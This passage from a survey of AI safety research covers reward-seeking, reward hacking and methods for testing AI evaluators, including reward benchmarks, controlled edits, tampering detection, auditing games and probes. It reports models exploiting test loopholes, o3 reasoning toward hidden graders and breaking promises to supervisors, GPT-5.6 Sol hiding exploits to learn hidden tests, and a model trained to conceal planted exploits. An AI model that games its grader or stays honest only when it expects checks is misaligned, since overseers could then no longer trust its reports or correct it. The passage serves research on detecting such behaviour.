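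The rule matters for oversight because developers also use rewards to train overseers. Suppose a company rewards an AI judge for matching its reviewers' verdicts. Like the human simulator in the vault example, the judge may learn to predict the reviewers, and so approve the repair that skips 29 February. The simulator always imitates the same viewer, but a judge that follows its grader will change its verdicts once it believes the grading has changed, which makes it possible to test for the rule.

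### Pursuing reward and being shaped by it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree. A model seeks reward to the extent that it has an internal picture of its grader and its beliefs about the grader's preferences guide what it does. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model at work. The definition applies to a model on a particular kind of input, because a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The definition also allows for different motives. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it only to avoid being retrained.

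Reward hacking differs from reward seeking, and either can occur without the other. A coding assistant that marks difficult tests as "skip" out of habit is reward hacking, even if it never considers how its work will be graded. Another assistant might think constantly about the grader, conclude that it checks carefully, and repair the date function properly for that reason. It is seeking reward, but nobody looking at the repair would find anything wrong.

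Reinforcement learning uses reward to shape a model, but *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that the model won't necessarily pursue reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The button reinforces the calculations the robot is making at those moments, which are about trash and bins. If the room happens to be blue, nobody expects the robot to end up caring about blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to care about the button. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their overriding aim.

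Turner's target is narrower than reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. In the essay, a "reward optimizer" reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A model can take account of its grader's preferences without going that far, so evidence of reward-seeking doesn't refute Turner's main claim. But two of the essay's qualifications have become more important since 2022. First, training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because mazes and sonnets would both reinforce it, while only mazes would reinforce a habit specific to mazes. Second, Turner had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so, unlike the robot, it already has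 thoughts about the grader that training can reinforce.

### How models come to know their graders

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how a model learns what its grader rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it would match every expected answer. The model never saw the tests or a description of the loopholes. To measure whether the programs worked, they used a complete set of tests that didn't affect the reward.

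The score on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12 as the share of outright hacks approached 0.65. At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what explained any difference. The model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at describing loopholes. All three improved before hacking became frequent. Models that did well on these questions while they still rarely hacked tended to hack often later.

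When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the model exploited the remaining ones. When they rewarded it using the complete tests instead, the hacking mostly stopped, but the model could still answer the questions about loopholes, and it quickly resumed hacking when they brought back the flawed tests. Removing the directions that represented this knowledge from the model's activations reduced hacking and left its coding ability largely intact, so the hacking depended partly on that knowledge.

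The ability to predict what a grader accepts could also help a model write programs that satisfy both the tests and the user, though. The order in which the abilities appeared is rather encouraging for evaluators. By step 140, the model was writing in its reasoning that its trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. It could still tell a real solution from one that only passed the tests, as an evaluator must, even though training on a flawed reward had taught it that the difference didn't affect its reward.

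Larger models also show signs of reasoning about graders. In one test, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Across their targeted tests, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The difference suggests that reading a model's reasoning misses some cases. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

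Reward hacking has not faded as models have improved. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. As with the assistant that skips difficult tests, a high cheating rate doesn't show whether a model cheats from habit or because it is tracking its grader.

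### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model that seeks reward and one that does what the user wants behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The usual way to expose a proxy is to add correctly labeled cases where the proxy and the intended goal give different answers. That fails here because a model that predicts the grader will also get the new cases right if the grader judges them correctly. Changing what the models believe about the grader does separate them.

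If an experimenter states the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give a few hand-picked examples of this. In one, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked exactly like loyalty to users. The researchers therefore used a training method, contrastive belief training, to give the model beliefs about what the grader prefers.

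1. Choose two ways of writing code that are equally good, such as building a list in a single expression (a "comprehension") or with a step-by-step loop.
2. Write a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, and another in which users strongly prefer loops. Have a language model expand each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
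3. Train one copy of the model on both sets of documents. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when users prefer them

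If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers, not how an AI behaves, because otherwise the model could imitate the AI in the documents.

The second party is necessary because a model can infer one party's preferences from another's. In early experiments, the documents covered one party at a time, and the researchers tested models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that tries to please only users might learn that the grader rewards comprehensions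 and infer that users want them too. Putting the grader and the users in direct conflict blocks that inference.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party that the version had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. The reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had a mean grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

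The unmodified model, an ordinary released model that nobody had trained to cheat, scored 33 points, so it already followed the grader's supposed taste over other people's to a noticeable degree. The increase to 86 indicates that learning to cheat on tests can change how a model responds to its grader on questions of style, where cheating is impossible.

### Promises kept for the grader

The study mainly tested o3 at several points during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. Across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents left out the grader and set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another, the gaps between them changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's stated preferences.

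The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one evaluation, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

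| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column gives the difference in log odds between the two copies, the scale on which the researchers report most of their coding results. A behaviour that occurs at rate R has log odds of ln(R / (1 − R)). This scale is useful because a behaviour that already occurs 95% of the time can rise by only five percentage points, however strongly the model responds. Here the log odds show the same pattern as the percentages. In the late version, the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70, compared with about 2 in the earlier version.

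The late version already broke its promise at about the same rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't cause the dishonesty behind the 87%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing left its behaviour roughly unchanged, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest. The late version was therefore able to keep a promise, and whether it did depended on what it had learned the grader rewards. In a second evaluation, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

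An overseer with this disposition would be hard to test. If it believes that its grader checks for honesty, it will report honestly throughout the test. Its good result is then weak evidence of how it will report when it believes that nobody will check, or that the checkers prefer good news. It is also hard to correct, because training against a dishonest report may teach the model only that this kind of report gets caught. Højmark and colleagues point to preliminary evidence from an earlier study, in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

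The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks also involved coding, where the researchers expected reward-seeking to be strongest because laboratories train heavily on coding and the tasks contain obvious clues about grading. On the earlier version of o3, both sets of belief-implanting documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The researchers balanced the length and variety of the documents for each party, but they can't rule out that some other difference made the grader's preferences more persuasive. In some environments, the models seldom recalled the implanted facts.

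*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for a training course, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Any of the many differences between Olmo's training and o3's could explain the failure to replicate. The result is at least evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, and it gives researchers two training runs to compare.

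### Why varied training may favour this rule

Whether a way of thinking spreads during reinforcement learning depends on how common it is and how well it pays. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows this idea from population genetics. For each batch of training, the strength of a behaviour changes by

change = k × (share of attempts that show the behaviour) × (average advantage of those attempts)

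where k is a constant for the training set-up. After fitting k on a single run, Beam's developers predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. They used such predictions to find and suppress bad habits like unnecessary formatting. This supports the general approach, although the behaviours were much simpler than a motive.

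The research group Geodesic used the same relationship in a toy model where honest work solves 80% of tasks and a hack always earns the reward. Suppose that at first, 30% of attempts are honest work, 5% are hacks and 65% are useless. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.29. Honest work has an advantage of 0.51 and gets a push of 0.3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.15. The hack has a larger advantage, 0.71, but is so rare that its push is only about 0.04, so training favours honest work. Later, when 95% of attempts are honest and 5% are hacks, the average reward is 0.81. Honest work is now slightly below average and gets a push of about −0.01, while the hack gets about +0.01. In this model, a start that favours honest work delays the hack, but enough training always leads to it.

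Training affects motives differently from hacks when the motives lead to the same actions. If a wish to help the user and a wish to please the grader both produce good repairs, both have the same advantage, and training reinforces the more common one more strongly. Geodesic proves that, under smooth training, the more common motive's lead keeps growing. A developer would see the same reward curve whichever motive won, and could tell them apart only on a task where they lead to different actions. Real training learns from a limited sample of attempts, so luck in the first few steps can also decide which motive wins.

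Geodesic's model has only one task. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, considers what happens when there are many. A model practices a habit specific to one kind of task only when that task comes up, but a habit of asking what the grader checks may carry over from each task to the others. As a simplified example, suppose a developer trains a model on a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, divided equally among N kinds of task. The model reasons about the grader in 1 of every 100 attempts and relies on task-specific habits in the rest. What it learns from reasoning about the grader carries over to every other kind of task at a tenth of its strength, while the task-specific habits don't carry over at all.

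| Kinds of task | Practice of the specific habit, per kind | Practice of reasoning about the grader, per kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 + 10 ≈ 10 |

With ten kinds of task, the specific habits get about 50 times as much practice as reasoning about the grader, while with a thousand kinds both get equal practice. If only one attempt in 1,000 reasoned about the grader, equal practice would require about 10,000 kinds of task. The essay's simulations show a similar pattern. The less common reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

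This result holds only if reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over at least as well as more direct skills do. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader, and that each attempt either seeks reward or doesn't. It calls these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on small models to check them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes some progress on this. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

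But other strategies also work everywhere. A reader of the March essay pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well too. For an evaluator, the more important rival to reward-seeking is working out what the user intended and doing that, which applies to mazes, sonnets and date functions. Turner had already made much the same point, noting that a broad curriculum selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In the table above, an assistant that reasoned about the user's intention in one attempt in 100 would get the same amount of practice as one that reasoned about the grader equally often.

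Variety in training tasks explains why a general rule might replace narrow habits, but not which general rule. When graders are accurate, doing what was intended and reasoning about the grader earn the same reward, so whichever starts out more common has an advantage. Each grader mistake that a model can predict favors reasoning about the grader. A developer who adds a thousand new kinds of task with carelessly written tests may therefore do more harm than one who adds a hundred with good tests. This conjecture could be tested with contrastive belief training, by comparing models trained on accurate and faulty graders with equally varied tasks.

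### Changing what a shortcut teaches

Developers can't remove every mistake from their graders, so some have tried to change what a model learns from the mistakes. With inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. For the date function, they might add a sentence to the prompt saying that this is only an exercise and any way of passing the tests is fine. The table of ten stored answers is then an acceptable response. It still earns the reward, but the reward no longer reinforces going against the user's wishes. The developers leave the extra sentence out when they deploy the model.

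In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their training tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. A one-line change to the prompt reduced that wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the models still hacked in over 99% of cases. It is hard to explain why the same actions and rewards led to quite different behaviour elsewhere unless training also reinforces some interpretation of why the action was right.

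Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting a partial remedy because it narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but they note later work in which it still generalized badly. Developers also have to suspect a shortcut before they can permit it. A policy trained this way gets plenty of practice at finding out what a grader accepts, and Beigi and colleagues saw that ability develop before hacking did.

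In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called confessions, in which a model reports on its own work. After GPT-5 Thinking finished a task, OpenAI asked it to report whether it had followed the letter and the spirit of its instructions. A separate judge rewarded the report only for honesty, and the report could not affect the reward for the original work. An assistant that had passed its tests by submitting a table of stored answers would keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting what it had done. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

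The method relies on the fact that models that hack tend to know they are departing from what the user intended. When METR asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, o3 could often say that the plan didn't, and a confession gives a model a reason to volunteer that answer. The method works less well for mistakes the model hasn't noticed, such as the missing 29 February, because an honest report would not mention them.

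A reward-seeking model can do very well at confessions, because a grader rewards those too. OpenAI assumes that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to satisfy that grader, since a false account has to be invented and might conflict with the evidence. This is plausible when the grader can compare the confession with the code, but less so when it can't follow the work, because an admission and a smooth denial might then look equally honest. Labels that nobody could confirm led Bottman and Oblomkov's models to bluff, and a grader that rewards unconfirmed claims of good conduct would create the same incentive.

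## Tests of whether an evaluator tracks intent

Before relying on an evaluator, developers can test it on cases whose correct verdicts they already know. The test can show whether the evaluator follows the intended concept or a proxy only if it includes separating cases, where the two lead to different verdicts. On all other cases, an evaluator that follows the proxy does as well as one that follows the intended concept.

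Suppose a developer tests two evaluators on 1,000 repairs to date functions. For 980 of them, "does what the user intended" and "passes the ten tests" lead to the same verdict. The other 20, or 2%, are separating cases, such as repairs that look up answers in a stored table. One evaluator always follows the proxy, which is whether the repair passes the ten tests. The other follows the intended concept but makes careless mistakes on about 3% of cases.

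| Evaluator | 980 ordinary cases | 20 separating cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proxy | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Follows the intended concept, with some mistakes | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A developer who compares only the overall scores will pick the wrong evaluator. If s is the share of separating cases, a the accuracy on ordinary cases and b the accuracy on separating cases, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × a + s × b

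With s at 0.02, raising b from 0 to 100% adds only two points to the overall score, so the developer has to measure b separately. Twenty cases are too few to do this precisely. An evaluator that misjudges 14% of such cases will still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without a mistake. This assumes that later cases resemble the test cases, which stops being true once a policy starts searching for the evaluator's errors.

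Developers often create test cases that separate intent from a proxy. For example, if they delete the line that handles 29 February from a working program, they know the program is now wrong, even though it still looks tidy. But they have to suspect a particular proxy first, because testing an evaluator on twenty lookup tables doesn't reveal whether it also favours long comments. Correctly labelled cases don't expose an evaluator that predicts its grader's judgements, so contrastive belief training instead changes what the model believes about the grader.

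### Benchmarks of paired answers

Researchers usually test a reward model on a benchmark where it must score a good answer above a bad answer to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this harder by giving one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other benchmarks.

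Several parts of the benchmark consist largely of separating cases. In one, the prompt includes a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks which answers obey it. Scoring general quality would not identify those answers. In another, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they may be fluent and well organized but off topic. A third part uses questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap between two right answers, such as red and green.

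The best reward model averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on detecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on judging whether answers met precise constraints. The average is therefore of little use to a developer who needs exact instructions followed.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. For each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, they had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers written by one policy. The scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

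Benchmark scores predicted results much less well when a policy was trained against the reward model. Across 17 reward models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers hardly improved the policy. These came from a different line of models than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own models instead of using that reward model directly.

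Other papers have also found weak relationships between reward models' benchmark scores and the results of using those models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns the preferences of individual users, compared benchmarks' rankings of reward models with rankings based on the results of using them. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results when reward models were used to choose among several answers, and 0.37 when they were used for training. The two older benchmarks reached 0.14 at most.

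Accuracy is a limited test partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally, whether or not the policy can exploit it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors help training, and proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm an error does. These usually predicted the policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

A judge's accuracy can also fall when it evaluates newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to recognize the correct one of two solutions to a hard mathematics problem. Some judges learned from the solutions of older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and then judged those of newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all combinations of three judge models and three training methods.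 Training the judges on the newer models' solutions instead improved their accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. A benchmark built from older models' answers may therefore overstate how accurately a judge will grade a newer model.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When an AI judge explains its verdicts, testers can check the explanations as well as the verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

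To find out why, Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons behind the correct verdicts. In an example they give, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. One answer is kind and offers advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A judge that prefers the kind answer because bullet points are easy to scan has reached the right verdict for a reason that will fail on other cases. They define

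spurious correctness = correct verdicts with an unsound reason / all correct verdicts

and used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
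| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

On ordinary pairs, the answer with bullet points is also the kinder one, so accuracy can't show which of the two features a judge relies on. A policy in training can produce bullet points without kindness, and a judge that relies on bullet points would reward it for doing so.

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make it more likely to reach them for unsound reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but this spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded only correct verdicts with sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. With a smaller model, training on verdicts alone barely changed spurious correctness on that benchmark. The results still pose a problem for the selection premise, because the judge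 learned to justify its verdicts differently even though both kinds of training used the same labels.

A low rate of spurious correctness does not prove that the judge relied on the reasons it wrote, because a model may reach its verdict on other grounds and then write a plausible explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of all the judges tested, at 5.6% or less, but it also wrote the reference reasons, so its low rate may partly reflect agreement with itself.

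### Controlled edits

A more direct way to find out what a score depends on is to change one property of an answer and leave the rest alone. For the date function, a tester could take a working repair and make two edits:

| Edit | Evaluator that tracks intent | Evaluator that tracks tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove comments and formatting | Score stays the same | Score falls |
| Delete the line that handles 29 February | Score falls | Score stays the same |

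*DynaCF* (2026) measures the effect of edits like the one in the top row. It takes a pair in which one answer is better, rewrites the better answer to neutralize its length, format, tone or stock phrases, and compares the reward model's margin before and after:

margin = score of better answer − score of worse answer

Suppose a reward model gives the repair 2.0 and the table of stored answers 1.2, a margin of 0.8. After the tester removes the repair's comments, the repair's score drops to 0.9 and the margin becomes −0.3. The margin has changed by 1.1 and the preference has flipped, so the reward model had ranked this pair correctly only because the repair had comments. If no valid rewrite is available, the method records a sensitivity of zero, so a low average sensitivity could partly reflect pairs that nobody could test.

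*RM-Bench* (2024) used the same idea to build a benchmark. Its hardest comparisons pair a correct answer in a plain style with an incorrect one that is longer or more elaborately formatted. State-of-the-art reward models of the time got only 46.6% of these right, which is worse than guessing. In the chat part of the benchmark, policies trained with reward models that did better on the hard comparisons also tended to get ratings that depended less on style.

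The edit in the bottom row damages a quality that matters. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer so that one real quality gets worse and as little else as possible changes, then trains on the results. The paper describes perfect edits as intractable and its own rewrites as imperfect approximations. A rewrite that introduces a factual error may also make the answer shorter or less confident, in which case a lower score doesn't show that the reward model penalized the error.

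Testers can also look for the properties that drive a score without editing anything. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted a small reward model's scores with

score = constant for the prompt + sum of (weight × whether the feature is present) + error

With other features held equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that was not eloquent. These are correlations, and the eloquent answers may have been better in ways that no label captured. Revel and colleagues therefore rewrote answers in a more positive tone and found that the reward model then disagreed more often with people's choices.

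Even before any rewriting, the reward model ranked 26% of the pairs opposite to the human choice. Some of the human labels were probably wrong or arbitrary, so a reward model that matched them all would have been a worse evaluator. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked opposite to it both before and after training on the human labels, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as the humans both times.

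Passing a set of controlled edits shows that the evaluator ignores the surface features on the tester's list and notices the faults on it, but the test doesn't cover unlisted features that a policy may find. Somebody also has to decide what counts as surface. Comments don't change what the date function does, but a user who has to maintain the code may well have wanted them.

### Sensors that show a success that did not happen

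In the SmartVault example, the cameras show a diamond that a robber has already taken. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, turned this thought experiment into four text datasets. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements that are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something interfered with them. Given a model that predicts the measurements well, a detection method must identify which apparent successes are real.

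This design leaves ordinary cases out of the score. Suppose a set contains 100 real successes and 100 faked ones, and every sensor reads positive in all 200. An evaluator that has learned to predict the sensors gives all 200 cases the same high score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it predicts every sensor correctly. In the date function example, the sensors are the ten test results, and the table of stored answers makes all ten read positive.

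Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the best possible performance. High performance would show that a method can recognize the kinds of tampering the researchers wrote into the data, but a fixed dataset does not test the method against a policy that could find tampering it misses. The researchers recommended that follow-up work train a policy and measure success more directly, and that people developing ways to control how models generalize try them on tampering cases.

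Such cases have since occurred with real models. For example, o3 disabled the timing function in METR's test. In SpecBench, the visible tests served as the sensors, and the researchers used the hidden tests to determine which successes were real.

### Finding a planted proxy

All these tests start with a proxy the tester already suspects. An auditing game tests whether people can find one they don't know about. One group plants a tendency in a model, and other groups try to discover it without being told what it is.

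Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), researchers trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models rate recipes more highly if they include chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and another was that they penalize a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. The model tended to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide this tendency from anyone who asked.

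Three of the four teams discovered what the model was doing. Those three had access to its parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only converse with it. An evaluator's owner usually has the kind of access the successful teams had, but outsiders who can only submit cases and read the verdicts are in the fourth team's position.

Researchers have since used the same model to test new methods. *Diff Mining* compares a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning, and lists the words that stand out. For the model from the auditing game, the list included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", each of which points to one of the planted beliefs. "AI" was also near the top, which points to what all 52 beliefs have in common. An investigator could find these clues without guessing any of the beliefs in advance.

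A planted proxy is probably easier to find than one that develops by itself. The researchers trained 52 odd, specific beliefs into the model in a separate stage, so comparing the model before and after that stage will reveal unusual words. When a reward model learns to favour tidy code from thousands of ordinary preferences, no word stands out as much as "chocolate". The teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary reward model can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was too short, although a good record on planted proxies makes it more likely that the model is sound.

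### Reading the evaluator's internals

Researchers can also open up the evaluator and look at the calculations behind its scores. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. If h is the list of activations, then

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that ideally corresponds to one recognizable idea, and each f measures how strongly that idea is present. There are many more features than activations, but nearly all the f's are zero for any particular text, so a person can look at the few that are active.

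*SAFER* (2025) applies this to an existing reward model. It runs preferred and rejected answers to safety-related prompts through the model and keeps the features with the top rating for relevance to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features into the reward model, so that its score is a weighted sum of them. Suppose that for some repair, the feature for a clear explanation has strength 0.9 and weight 2.0, and the feature for unusual dates has strength 0.3 and weight 1.0. The score is 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the developer can see that most of it comes from the explanation. This design need not reduce accuracy much. A four-billion-parameter model built this way scored 73.8% on RewardBench 2, slightly above a conventional reward model with twice as many parameters.

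Feature labels need to be interpreted carefully. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used a reward signal to divide solutions into two classes, then looked for features that differed between them. The differences were modest and spread over many features. One of the clearer features responded to mathematical terms such as "matrix" and "theta". Another responded to words like "think", "formula" and "remember", but also to common function words, so its meaning was uncertain. The paper does not claim that either feature causes good reasoning. If good solutions are usually complete and bad ones often break off, a feature that detects completeness will separate them just as well as one that detects correctness, which is the confound in the title.

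Suppose researchers fit a probe to a reward model's activations, and it distinguishes correct code repairs from incorrect ones with high accuracy. This supports the premise that the model has information about correctness, but its score may not depend on that information. For example, a reward model might have only two activations, one that tracks how tidy the code is and one that tracks whether it is correct. If the scoring head gives them weights of 2 and 0, the score depends entirely on tidiness, even though the probe can read correctness perfectly from the second activation.

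In general, if u is the list of weights in the scoring head and v is the probe's direction, moving the activations a distance δ along v changes the score by

δ × (u · v)

In the example, u · v is zero, so moving the activations towards "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't change the score. Researchers can therefore test an evaluator by moving its activations in those directions and seeing whether the score changes. The formula is exact only for the last layer, just before the scoring head, so for earlier layers they have to run the rest of the network. Beigi and colleagues did something similar to a policy when they removed its knowledge of loopholes. The check matters because a model can keep a distinction it no longer reports, as Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models did.

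Even if the score does respond, the probe's direction may not represent correctness. Researchers choose the direction using repairs they can label, and on those repairs "correct" and "looks correct to an expert" may coincide. The probes that followed a professor's opinion in Canavan and colleagues' experiments would have seemed to detect truth on any dataset where the professor was always right. Probing the evaluator gives testers a new kind of evidence, but to interpret it they still need separating cases, where what is correct differs from what looks correct to an expert.

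### Agreement with experts

Much of the work that people want evaluators to judge has no answer key, and the nearest substitute is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that uses expert opinion to test evaluators on AI safety research proposals. The evaluator sees two proposals and has to say which one experienced researchers preferred.

Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, two researchers rating the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and the ratings differed by at least two points. This left 92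 comparisons among 50 proposals.

Estimated human accuracy was 77%, based on checking these preferences against the ratings of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two ratings in a check often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored as low as 41%. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from a guesser. Some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, which makes the uncertainty larger than that range suggests. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

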